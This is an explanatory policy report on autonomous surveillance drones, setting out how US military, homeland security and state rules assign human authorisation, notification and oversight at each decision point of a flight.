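# Autonomous surveillance drones in military and security use: human authorisation, notification and oversight

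## Surveillance drones and the points at which people control them

A surveillance drone is an uncrewed aircraft that people use to watch, record or track, whether or not it could carry weapons. Armies use them to see what lies ahead of their troops, police forces to search for suspects and missing people, and border services to patrol coasts and land frontiers. Most are semi-autonomous, which means they perform some functions, such as flying a route or tracking a vehicle, without continuous human control, while people make other decisions. Military orders, aviation law, privacy law and police policy all apply to those human decisions. Under these rules, a particular person must approve a flight, others must be told about it, and someone must be able to check it and stop it. Whether people can follow the rules, and show that they did, depends on where in a flight a person still makes decisions.

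### The aircraft and their users

Armed forces usually sort drones by weight. Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes three classes. Class I drones weigh under 150 kg, stay up for one to three hours, reach about 80 km and generally carry no weapons. Class II drones weigh 150 to 600 kg and stay up for about ten hours, and some models can carry light missiles. Class III covers everything heavier, including aircraft that can stay up for a day or more.

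The UK Ministry of Defence's *New 'spy' drones to give Army greater powers on the battlefield* (September 2026) lists purchases ranging from 245 drones that weigh less than 250 g each to the AR5, a long-endurance aircraft that can carry 50 kg of cameras and sensors. The AR5 will replace Watchkeeper, which the Army has flown since 2014.

Police and border fleets have grown too. The French Gendarmerie has more than 650 drones, according to Shephard Media's *Eurosatory 2026*. Frontex, the EU's border and coast guard agency, hires long-endurance drones under contracts that also supply the operators, so the person at the controls may work for a company. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reported in *Sınır güvenliği için termal kameralı 391 dron envantere alındı* that border units received 391 thermal-camera drones in 2025 and 2026. In North Carolina, a sheriff's office has installed three drone docking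 stations that the maker says cover up to 200 square miles, according to DroneXL's *Forsyth County Sheriff Builds First U.S. A2Z AirDock Drone Network* (2026).

### What the software does

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes drone control as three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable. The middle loop handles navigation, which means reaching waypoints on time and staying out of no-fly zones. The outermost loop is mission and payload management, in which a person watches the sensor images and decides how to respond. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail with it, and an operator who has to fly by hand has little attention left for the camera.

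Software first took over the inner control loops, which fly the aircraft. Automatic route-following dates from the 1970s. In the opening chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume, Paul Scharre notes that by 2015 hobby drones costing under $1,000 could take off, land, fly a programmed route and follow a moving GPS signal, which gave them more autonomy than the Reaper, a large military drone.

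In 2007 Cummings and colleagues thought that the outermost loop needed judgement and abstract reasoning that automation generally could not supply. Software now handles part of that loop. The UK has tested a small helicopter drone called Ghost that flies itself and uses image analysis to identify and track targets, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022). Police drones increasingly come with automated tracking, which keeps the camera on a chosen subject. In January 2026 the police in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, adopted a drone with a 16-foot wingspan that navigates between waypoints and has a built-in tracker, while officers operate its cameras, according to BGR's *A New Police Drone From Lockheed Martin Is Out*.

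When a drone loses its radio connection to the operator (a "lost link"), it follows pre-set instructions. The Predator and the Global Hawk, two large American drones, can continue on their planned route without the link. The navigation system may also switch to another route, such as a climb to regain the signal or a return to base.

### Autonomy belongs to functions

Some classifications assign a single level of autonomy to a whole aircraft. *Advanced Algorithms of Collision Free Navigation and Flocking for Autonomous UAVs* (2021) follows the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in sorting drones into remotely controlled, teleoperated, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. Scharre considers such labels meaningless unless one names the task. A self-driving car finds its own way, for example, but the passenger still picks the destination. Similarly, a drone may land by itself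 while one person steers its camera and another decides whether it flies.

Even a single function can allow different degrees of human control. *Cooperative interface of a swarm of UAVs* (2008) gives landing three modes: the operator lands the drone manually, the drone lands itself and the operator cannot intervene, or the drone lands itself but the operator can disconnect the autopilot. A rule requiring "human control of landing" would clearly allow the first mode and forbid the second, but people could dispute whether it allowed the third.

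The usual terms for a person's role in a machine's operation come from engineering. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a function for a while, then stops and waits for the person's input. With a human on the loop, the machine continues by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the person cannot intervene.

Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits until a person approves it. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless a person objects in time. If the operator is distracted and does not respond, the machine therefore waits under management by consent but acts under management by exception.

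Requiring the operator's consent adds to their workload each time the machine needs approval. Letting the machine act unless the operator vetoes it encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Cummings and colleagues cite the US Army's Patriot air-defence system in the Iraq war, which gave its operators about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

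One person supervising ten drones cannot approve every turn, so larger fleets push human control towards handling exceptions. *GURU* (2026), a paper on multi-agent automation, notes that US civil rules let one person fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. It proposes that the human should move from continuous piloting to setting the mission and its constraints, handling exceptions and giving authorisation.

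Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale makes finer distinctions, with ten levels of automation. Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez, writing in Williams and Scharre's volume, apply it to aircraft navigation function by function. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. From level 7 the computer acts without giving the human a chance to approve or veto. At level 7 it must inform the human afterwards, at level 8 it does so only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to.

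### Permission, notice and checking

"Human control" can refer to different requirements. Human authorisation means that a given action may begin or continue only if a named or designated person approves it. A notification duty is an obligation to tell someone (an operator, air traffic control, a regulator, a legislature or the public) that something will happen or has happened. Oversight is supervision before, during and after a flight by people who can question, stop or sanction what others do.

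Authorisation, notification and oversight can each exist without the others. A police drone may take off on a supervisor's order without the people below being told. A drone at level 7 may report to its operator that it has begun to follow someone, even though the operator did not approve the tracking. A parliamentary committee that receives a yearly count of flights has been notified, but it has oversight only if it can ask to see more and its objections have consequences.

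In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations using AI systems of any kind must deliberately assign oversight to people who both monitor the system and intervene in it. These people may do so during operation or later, based on patterns across many cases. To intervene, they need authority, skill and an action that is still available at that moment. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation can otherwise make its overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

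### A road near a village

Suppose two soldiers, border guards or police officers have one small unarmed drone and orders to watch a road that passes a village. Headquarters believes someone moves weapons along the road after dark. The drone chooses its own path inside an approved area, keeps its camera on the road, marks vehicles and people, and can follow any of them. One team member operates the drone from a tablet, and the other leads the team and talks to headquarters.

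*Meaningful human control of drones* (Steen, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2022) presents a scenario in which two soldiers on a United Nations peace mission have a highly autonomous, unarmed reconnaissance drone. *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) presents a scenario for planning a military surveillance flight that must stay inside its area of operations, out of a restricted zone and away from an electronic-warfare threat.

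People or software make at least nine decisions between the first order and the deletion of the last video file. The following is one possible set of decisions for the village road, though actual rules differ by country and service.

| Decision point | Who approves | Who hears of it | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasking | The commander or senior officer who wants the road watched | The team | A written order with a purpose and an end time |
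| Route approval | The officer responsible for the mission | Whoever manages the airspace | The planned path and the zones it must avoid |
| Launch | The team leader | Headquarters, air traffic control | Time of launch, weather, pre-flight checks |
| Change of area | The officer who approved the original area | Headquarters, air traffic control | Old and new boundaries, with the reason |
| Following one person | The team leader, unless the tracker starts by itself | The operator, through an alert on the tablet | When tracking began, and who or what began it |
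| Identifying that person | Someone senior to the team | Headquarters | The image, the database, the strength of the match, the person who accepted it |
| Lost link | Whoever approved the pre-set instructions before take-off | The operator, when the picture stops | The drone's own log, once it lands |
| Passing data to another body or a weapon crew | The team leader or headquarters | The recipient | What went to whom, and how certain it was |
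| Keeping the data | The organisation that holds it, under a retention rule | Seldom the people in the pictures | A deletion date, and proof of deletion |

The top rows are the easiest to fill in. In Verdiesen and colleagues' procedure, planners check that they have a map and suitable weather, then check the three boundaries, and then seek approval. If the answer is no, they must resolve the reason before continuing. After the flight, someone compares the path flown with the boundaries and notes any violation in a debrief report. This works because the boundaries are norms, meaning rules concrete enough to check. A flight track shows whether the drone entered a restricted zone but not whether the flight respected villagers' privacy, which Verdiesen and colleagues leave to future work.

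Whether a person must approve a change of area depends on how much freedom the drone has. Theunissen and Suarez describe unmanned aircraft that need the pilot's approval for any departure from the planned path. Steen and colleagues imagine a drone whose team approves an area and whose software chooses the route and height within it. The drone may circle a building to get several views. Its height matters to the village because a low pass can feel like a threat even from an unarmed aircraft.

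Steen and colleagues sketch how software might choose between flying high and flying low over a village. It scores each option as u = 5t + 3p + r, where t stands for the safety of the troops, p for the feelings of the local population and r for the drone's chance of getting home. Flying high scores 2, 0 and 2 on these, which gives u = 12. Flying low scores 2, −2 and 1, which gives u = 5, so the drone stays high. They call the example a gross simplification, and it has no term for picture quality, the obvious reason to fly low. In this example, a person approves the weights 5, 3 and 1 beforehand, and the software then chooses the height of each pass without further approval.

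When a drone follows one person, surveillance shifts from a place to an individual, and with a built-in tracker this may take one tap on a screen. Identification goes further. Soldiers distinguish between detecting that something is there, recognising that it is a person, and identifying who the person is or which group they belong to. For identification, a police or border service might use remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by comparing their faces, for example, with a database. In Steen and colleagues' scenario, the operator sorts what the drone finds into categories such as enemy troops who pose a threat or unimportant non-combatants. A wrong label given at this stage stays attached to the data when it is passed on.

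Steen and colleagues note that an operator's decision to relay a drone's sighting to headquarters can lead to the use of lethal force, and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology observes that unarmed systems may play a key part in identifying targets. Mark Roorda, writing in Williams and Scharre's volume, describes six phases in NATO's targeting process. In the second, staff must verify the accuracy and credibility of the intelligence behind a target. They can do this properly only if the record shows whether a soldier recognised the target or accepted a suggestion from the software. Policy on autonomy in weapon systems, such as the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, applies to the weapon used at the end of this process.

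If operators lose the link to a drone, they can no longer stop it. Verdiesen and colleagues assume no contact during flight, and accept that nobody can then see a violation as it happens or intervene. People therefore have to give all authorisation before take-off and check for violations after the drone lands.

### What would count as evidence

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system and the people around it will meet stated requirements. An assurance case is the structured argument that links a claim about the system to that evidence. For example, the claim might be that nobody on the village road is tracked individually unless the team leader agrees. A copy of the order proves that the rule exists. Software tests could show that the tracker stays off until the leader approves, and trials with operators could show whether leaders look at the picture before approving.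 Logs from real flights would show whether approval came before or after the tracking began. An auditor with access to the video could then check whether the logs are complete.

Such evidence is hard to obtain. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reported in 2022 that people in the field lacked suitable tools and processes for testing military AI and automation. Gaube and colleagues would also want more than compliance, because they judge oversight by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe, which even complete approval records cannot show. It therefore remains an open question what evidence would show, for drones in actual use, that the right person gave permission, that those with a right to know were told, and that someone with the power to object checked.

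## What military rules require

Nobody can show that the right person approved a drone's action unless a rule identifies that person. American military policy has such rules for autonomous weapons but very few for drones that only carry out surveillance. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". However, it excludes unarmed platforms, whether autonomous or not, and autonomous systems that are not weapons. An unarmed autonomous surveillance drone is excluded on both grounds.

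### What the directive asks of weapons

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It counts as autonomous even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank them.

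Unless a listed exception applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops use it. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are involved in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before use.

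Before development, these officials verify that the weapon will operate only within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or prompt the operator for further input. They also check plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. Before troops use the weapon, they check that it has been tested realistically, that trained operators can understand the controls, and that someone is watching for changes in surroundings, data or use that could make the weapon fail. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review.

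Several of these checks would suit a surveillance drone with little rewording. A limit on time and area is much like the boundaries that planners set for a reconnaissance flight. The directive also calls for controls that show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. This information would be useful to a team whose tracker can start by itself.

Still, extending the directive unchanged to unarmed drones would add less control than it might seem to, because the three officials approve a type of weapon for a range of uses rather than each use. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has also lacked a clear definition. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*, reads it as allowing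 a person to assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates by itself, rather than as requiring manual control.

Even arming the drone would not necessarily trigger the senior review, because semi-autonomous weapons are among the exceptions. Suppose the drone over the road carried a small missile, and its software found and ranked the people below while an operator chose whom to attack. The Department of Defense directive would then require testing, trained operators, a legal review and a written finding that the exception applied, but not the three officials' approval. When a weapon does need the senior review, the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need.

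### What applies to a drone that only watches

Where the directive does not apply, a surveillance drone comes under more general rules. The department's five ethical principles for artificial intelligence, adopted in February 2020, cover all its AI. Staff must exercise appropriate judgement and care, and take steps to minimise unintended bias. The AI must be traceable, meaning that the relevant people understand how it works and can audit its methods and data sources. It must also be reliable within defined uses, and governable, meaning that people can switch it off if it behaves in ways they did not intend.

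In the village road example, traceability would favour a tracker whose workings an auditor can examine, and governability would require an off switch. Neither principle specifies who must agree before the drone follows someone. If an operator taps on the wrong man, the tracker behaves as intended by following him, so the off switch does not address that mistake.

NATO's principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted in 2021, cover nearly the same topics. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to AI in defence generally, including in unarmed drones, but leave each ally to decide who approves what. Two allies may therefore have different rules on who can order a drone to follow a person, even when one country's drone sends video to the other's headquarters.

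The newest general rules come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It directs the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to adopt AI faster. Of its four policy "pillars" (adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability), the last two are relevant to surveillance drones.

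Under the assurance pillar, all AI that these bodies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must operate in accordance with law and policy. The memorandum defines the four terms:

- Reliability is performing as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions.
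- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed.

The pillar covers all AI, not only weapons, so it applies to the software on an unarmed drone. But its definition of controllability does not require anyone to consent before the drone acts. A drone at level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale could start following a villager, tell the operator only afterwards, and still meet the definition as long as the operator can stop it.

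The accountability pillar forbids these bodies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". It makes commanders and agency heads answerable for this at every level of command. The prohibition applies only where other rules require authorisation for surveillance or forbid it. The passages on privacy refer to American citizens, so they offer villagers abroad little protection. The memorandum also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

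Commentators disagree about how much this pillar is worth. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, is more favourable in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. But he points out that it does not settle whether the AI company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as unlawful surveillance, and he wants Congress to decide. The memorandum's wording seems to support his objection, since for now the bodies that conduct the surveillance also interpret the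 limits on it.

More detailed rules may follow. The White House memorandum ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days and standard testing methods within 120. It also announced a classified annex, so some of the rules will not be public.

### When a sighting selects a target

Suppose the tracker over the village road marks a lorry, and the team leader passes the lorry's position to an artillery crew. The Department of Defense directive covers a guided munition that can select targets automatically, but it excludes ordinary unguided shells, as well as the drone. If the crew fires unguided shells, software might have done most of the target-finding, yet no part of the chain would clearly fall under the policy on autonomy.

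The directive might apply to the drone if it counts as part of a weapon system. The directive relies on the department's dictionary of military terms to define "weapon system", but its description of semi-autonomous weapons includes software that tracks possible targets and points them out to operators. Officials could therefore argue that a drone used mainly to give a gun crew target information is part of the weapon system, although the directive's exclusion of unarmed platforms supports the opposite view.

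The law of war and the rules of engagement bind whoever orders the attack in either case. They apply at the end of the process, when the crew has a position and a label but may know little about how the drone's team determined them.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, proposes changing the definition so that software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides what to strike counts as a weapon system in its own right. Reviewers would then examine the processing of surveillance data without having to review every drone that collects it. One difficulty is that the same tracking software may be used both to watch for smugglers and to supply a gun crew with target data. Reviewers would have to judge the software by its foreseeable uses, and almost any military tracker could foreseeably help to find a target.

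Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions and sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap. For surveillance drones, a rule about passing on target information would be more useful. It could require the sender to record whether a person or the software identified the target, and how certain the identification was.

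### The overdue revision

The White House's June memorandum gave the Secretary of Defense, referred to there as the Secretary of War, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, until 3 September 2026. The department does not appear to have issued a new version by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. Under the memorandum, the update should ensure that adopted AI systems respect the chain of command, and the department should review the directive every year. The memorandum contains no request to reconsider the exclusion of unarmed platforms.

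Secretary Pete Hegseth had already set out his priorities in an AI strategy memorandum in January 2026. Basumallik and colleagues quote its slogan "speed wins" and its judgement that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. In the memorandum itself, Hegseth blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that kept new technology from troops.

Senator Ruben Gallego argued the opposite in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. He said the existing reviews ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, can be stopped and resist enemy manipulation. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians, after which host countries might restrict American bases or flights. He also asked about targeting recommendations from AI decision-support systems,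 which would take in a surveillance drone's data.

Congress has given itself a right to hear about changes. Basumallik and colleagues trace three duties through successive defence authorisation acts, the annual laws that set military policy:

- Since the act for fiscal year 2024, the department has had to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and explain why.
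- The 2025 act requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- The 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

Outsiders can check these notification duties because each has a recipient and most have a deadline and required contents. But a waiver that outlasts its expected duration does not need a fresh notice, and Basumallik and colleagues suggest an amendment to require one. All three duties follow the directive, so none covers an unarmed drone. The department must tell Congress within a month if it waives the review of an autonomous weapon, but these acts do not require anyone to tell Congress that an army has given its surveillance drones software that follows people by itself.

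### Proposals in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed much more detailed rules in its version of the authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027. As Liang describes them, covered systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an operation, and fall back safely to manual control. They would also have to give controllers enough data to monitor them and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. A separate repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

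The record of target selection matters most for surveillance, provided that it starts at the sensor. If it started only when the weapon received the target's position, it would omit how the drone's team and software had labelled the target.

The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. However, Basumallik and colleagues quote its requirement for procedures to identify the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" a use of force. This is close to what is missing in the village road case, but the House would require it only for force, not for surveillance.

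The Senate committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June. Like earlier rules, the Act as introduced exempts unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons from its general policy, its requirements for human judgement and its reviews.

One provision of the bill could apply to the data. It sorts AI capabilities into two risk levels, and the higher level includes any capability that uses information protected by the Privacy Act of 1974, the law on federal agencies' records about individuals. Any such capability would need a privacy impact assessment from a designated office. A face-matching service at headquarters might therefore need an assessment even if the drone that supplied the picture did not.

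The bill would also let the department use certain weapons that no human continuously monitors. The secretary would first have to determine that such a weapon is safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and notify the congressional defence committees. The exemption would apply if no committee objected within 30 days. This applies management by exception to Congress, so a committee too busy to respond would in effect have agreed.

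None of this is law yet. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November. If Congress does not enact one by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and Congress has to start again, with Reed in line to chair the Senate committee.

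The Pentagon is reorganising the people who would apply such rules. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes plans for a single headquarters over the military's scattered drone efforts, to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Senate committee's bill would create a similar command responsible for joint training and doctrine. Doctrine is a natural place for a common rule on who may order a drone to follow someone. However, the Pentagon command's approved mission concerns building and sustaining unmanned forces quickly and cheaply, and its mission statement includes nothing about approval or oversight.

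### Watching people inside the United States

Military surveillance at home raises a different problem from surveillance abroad, because the people being watched have constitutional rights against the government watching them. NSPM-11 requires AI use to respect those rights but does not specify who approves individual flights or searches.

The U.S. Senate bill from Coons and Reed would go further by requiring the department to get a warrant based on probable cause before using autonomy or AI to monitor, track, profile or target people reasonably believed to be in the United States. This requirement is separate from the sections that exempt unarmed platforms, so it would cover a surveillance drone. A judge, who is outside the chain of command, would decide whether to allow the use.

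The prohibition has wide exceptions, though. It would not apply to activities that comply with applicable law, or where another statute provides otherwise. A department lawyer who believed that existing law allowed a flight could conclude that it needed no warrant. Liang reports that the committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than proposals from other Democratic senators.

The private AI developer Anthropic briefly tried to act as a check in early 2026, when it refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the Pentagon demanded use for all lawful purposes and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

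NSPM-11 now requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule makes military sense because a supplier should not be able to switch off a unit's equipment during an operation. The rule also means that limits on surveillance have to come from inside the government or from the courts.

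### Junior or senior approval

Hegseth's memorandum of 10 July 2025, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, aimed to give combat units large numbers of cheap drones. It called for hundreds of American products to be approved for purchase, for experimental drone units by September 2025, and for drones in all major training events by 2027. Michael Meier, a law professor, outlines the memorandum in the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025) and discusses it as part of a shift toward making decisions about buying and integrating small drones at lower levels.

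The authority to buy a drone does not include the authority to decide whom it follows, but the two are connected in practice because a small unit with its own drones will make more surveillance decisions than one that has to request a flight from headquarters.

Meier also wants to move legal reviews of new weapons from senior Pentagon lawyers to military lawyers who serve closer to the front, with help from the central reviewers to keep decisions consistent. His main argument is that a central office would approve many changes to drones too late to be useful. He points to Ukraine, where soldiers modify drones quickly because they know the problems they face.

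The department has applied similar reasoning to counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memorandum directing commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Refusing a request now takes more work, because the official who rejects it must sign an explanation. If the responsible authority does not answer within 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's front office. Legal reviews of weapons should take ten days, and systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. The memorandum does not change the rules on operational use.

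The case for letting junior leaders approve surveillance is strongest when time is short. A lorry may leave the village road within a minute, and the team leader can see the live video and knows what normally happens there. A distant senior officer who receives forty such requests in a night may approve them all without looking closely, which would satisfy a rule but add little judgement.

Senior approval has other advantages. A team leader who wants the imagery is a poor judge of whether the unit should have it, while a senior officer can weigh effects beyond the unit. Gallego's warning about bases and overflight rights describes one such effect, since a platoon cannot see most of the diplomatic damage its mistakes cause and does not bear it. Having fewer approvers also makes decisions more consistent and easier to audit. Meier himself accepts that moving purchases to lower levels could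 bring unreviewed weapons to the battlefield.

Field modification makes that risk more serious for surveillance drones. Meier cites reports of soldiers adapting cheap drones to drop hand grenades. Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms, but a drone would lose that exclusion once a soldier attached a munition. Meier would require a new legal review after a significant change, but someone in the unit has to recognise and report the change.

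Neither side has much evidence about mistakes. Ukraine's experience supports Meier on the speed of innovation but does not show whether junior approval leads to more or fewer unlawful uses. Gallego's letter predicts harm but documents no cases. Whether senior or junior approval is better probably depends on the decision. Senior approval is a small burden for decisions that can be made before take-off, such as the area, the lost-link instructions, the database for identification and the deletion date. It is a much greater burden for following a vehicle that has just appeared, where a named junior leader with a written limit on time and distance may be the best available approver.

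### Other states and other aircraft

Some rules apply to military drones whether or not they carry weapons or use AI. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on international aviation, applies to civil aircraft, but Article 3 also restricts state aircraft, which include those in military, customs and police service. A state aircraft may not fly over another country's territory without that country's authorisation, by special agreement or otherwise. If the village lies near a border, international law therefore also affects the drone's permitted area, and a drone that follows a lorry across the border could put its state in breach. The treaty leaves states free to act as they need to in war.

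Article 3 also requires states to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they make rules for their own state aircraft. Each state decides how to do this. Armed forces may reserve a block of airspace, coordinate flights with air traffic control or keep drones well below the heights that other aircraft use. Aviation authorities commonly announce reserved airspace in a notice to pilots that gives the area, heights and times.

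Such a notice can conflict with secrecy, because anyone watching the road for the smugglers can also read it. However, it need not reveal the purpose of the flight, and reserving more airspace, or reserving it for longer, gives less away. The notice is meant to prevent collisions, so the villagers will not learn from it that someone is filming them.

### The village road under these rules

The table below applies these rules to an American military team flying the unarmed drone abroad, and notes the main differences for flights in the United States and under proposed laws. "None" means that Directive 3000.09, the AI principles, NSPM-11 and the Chicago Convention set no specific requirement. Unit orders, rules of engagement, intelligence rules or local law may still set one.

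| Decision point | Approver | Notice | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasking | The chain of command, with no rank specified | None | None |
| Route approval | The other state, if the route enters its territory; otherwise none | To other airspace users, as far as due regard requires | None |
| Launch | None | As for the route | None |
| Change of area | The other state, if the new area crosses its border; otherwise none | As for the route | None |
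| Following one person | None abroad; a judge at home under the Coons-Reed U.S. Senate bill, with wide exceptions | None | Auditable methods, but no log of each case |
| Identifying that person | None | None | Auditable methods; a privacy assessment under the same bill if the system uses protected data |
| Lost link | None for the pre-set instructions | None | None |
| Passing data to another body or a weapon crew | None for the transfer; the law of war binds whoever orders an attack | None | None now; target-selection records for covered systems under the Senate committee's text |
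| Keeping the data | None | None | None |

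## What the law requires of police, border and intelligence services

Police and border guards often have more specific rules than soldiers do for flying the same drone. In some places a judge must approve the flight, and in others they must notify a regulator of certain uses. But most of these rules cover either the decision to fly or the identification of a person. They don't cover following someone, which comes between the two. American and European law both have this gap, in different forms.

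### The Homeland Security directive

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) includes the agencies that patrol the borders and enforce immigration law. Its Directive 139-08 governs how they use AI, and a revised version took effect in September 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the directive also covers the department's intelligence staff, its national security systems and technology that others use on its behalf.

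Under the directive, the department's chief AI officer and other designated officials approve "use cases", or kinds of use, such as tracking people from border drones. One approval may therefore cover thousands of flights. These officials can also make an agency end a use that breaks the rules.

US Department of Homeland Security staff may not rely solely on AI output to arrest or search someone, seize property, impose a civil penalty or deny a government benefit. If a drone's software labels a man as armed, an officer needs more than that label to arrest him. It is hard to say how much more. An officer who glances at the video and agrees with the label has arguably added some human judgement, but only a little.

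The revision changed when human oversight is mandatory. The January 2025 version required it for AI that affected safety or rights, and for AI used in significant or final decisions. The new version requires it for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on matters such as civil rights, privacy or safety. This definition comes from an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office.

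FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* lists other requirements for high-impact uses: testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring for harm, staff training, fail-safes, a way to appeal and a way for users to give feedback. DHS has more than 50 such uses. If an agency first presumes that a use is high-impact but then decides it is not, the use does not have to meet the same standards. The border agency reclassified an identity app for travellers in this way, gave no reason, and erased the risk-management answers it had already published.

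A surveillance tower on the southern border shows how the definition might apply to a drone. The tower's software detects people, vehicles and animals, estimates whether each is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents (Froude, 2026, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*). DHS classed the tower as not high-impact because the AI "merely alerts" agents to an item. Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that agents cannot scan the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. She therefore considers the output a principal basis for the actions that follow.

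Froude's argument is persuasive about the people the tower fails to flag, since no agent reviews them. The argument is less certain for the people the tower does flag, because an agent may look at the picture and decide not to respond. Figures on how often agents reject alerts would help settle this, but Froude gives none. DHS could defend a drone's tracker in the same way, by arguing that the software only keeps the camera on someone while an officer decides what to do.

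The most disputed change lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including its list of prohibited uses. The officer must consult relevant officials, record the technical and operational reasons, and stay within law, regulation and government-wide policy. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, who objects that a waiver involves no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expects a capable official could always write a justification.

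An investigator could use the written reasons to reconstruct the decision, but would first have to learn that the waiver existed. This directive does not require DHS to tell Congress about a waiver, whereas the Pentagon must tell Congress when it waives a weapon review.

One ban it could lift covers improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals". The revision kept this ban almost unchanged. A drone following one man would not normally breach it, but a fleet following everyone who left the village might.

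The revised directive also instructs DHS to share its AI models across the department and the rest of government. Bowman thinks this could improve transparency, because the department should also publish code, but he worries that staff will use a model for a mission other than the one it was reviewed for. For example, a tracker that passed a privacy review for finding lost hikers could be used to follow migrants, although the reasons that justified the first use might not justify the second.

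### Minnesota's warrant rule

Minnesota regulates drone flights rather than drone software. The state legislature's 2020 statute, *Use of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, requires police to have a search warrant to use a drone unless one of eleven exceptions applies. The exceptions include emergencies that threaten life, disasters, serious road crashes, searches for missing people, officer training, and public events with a heightened safety risk.

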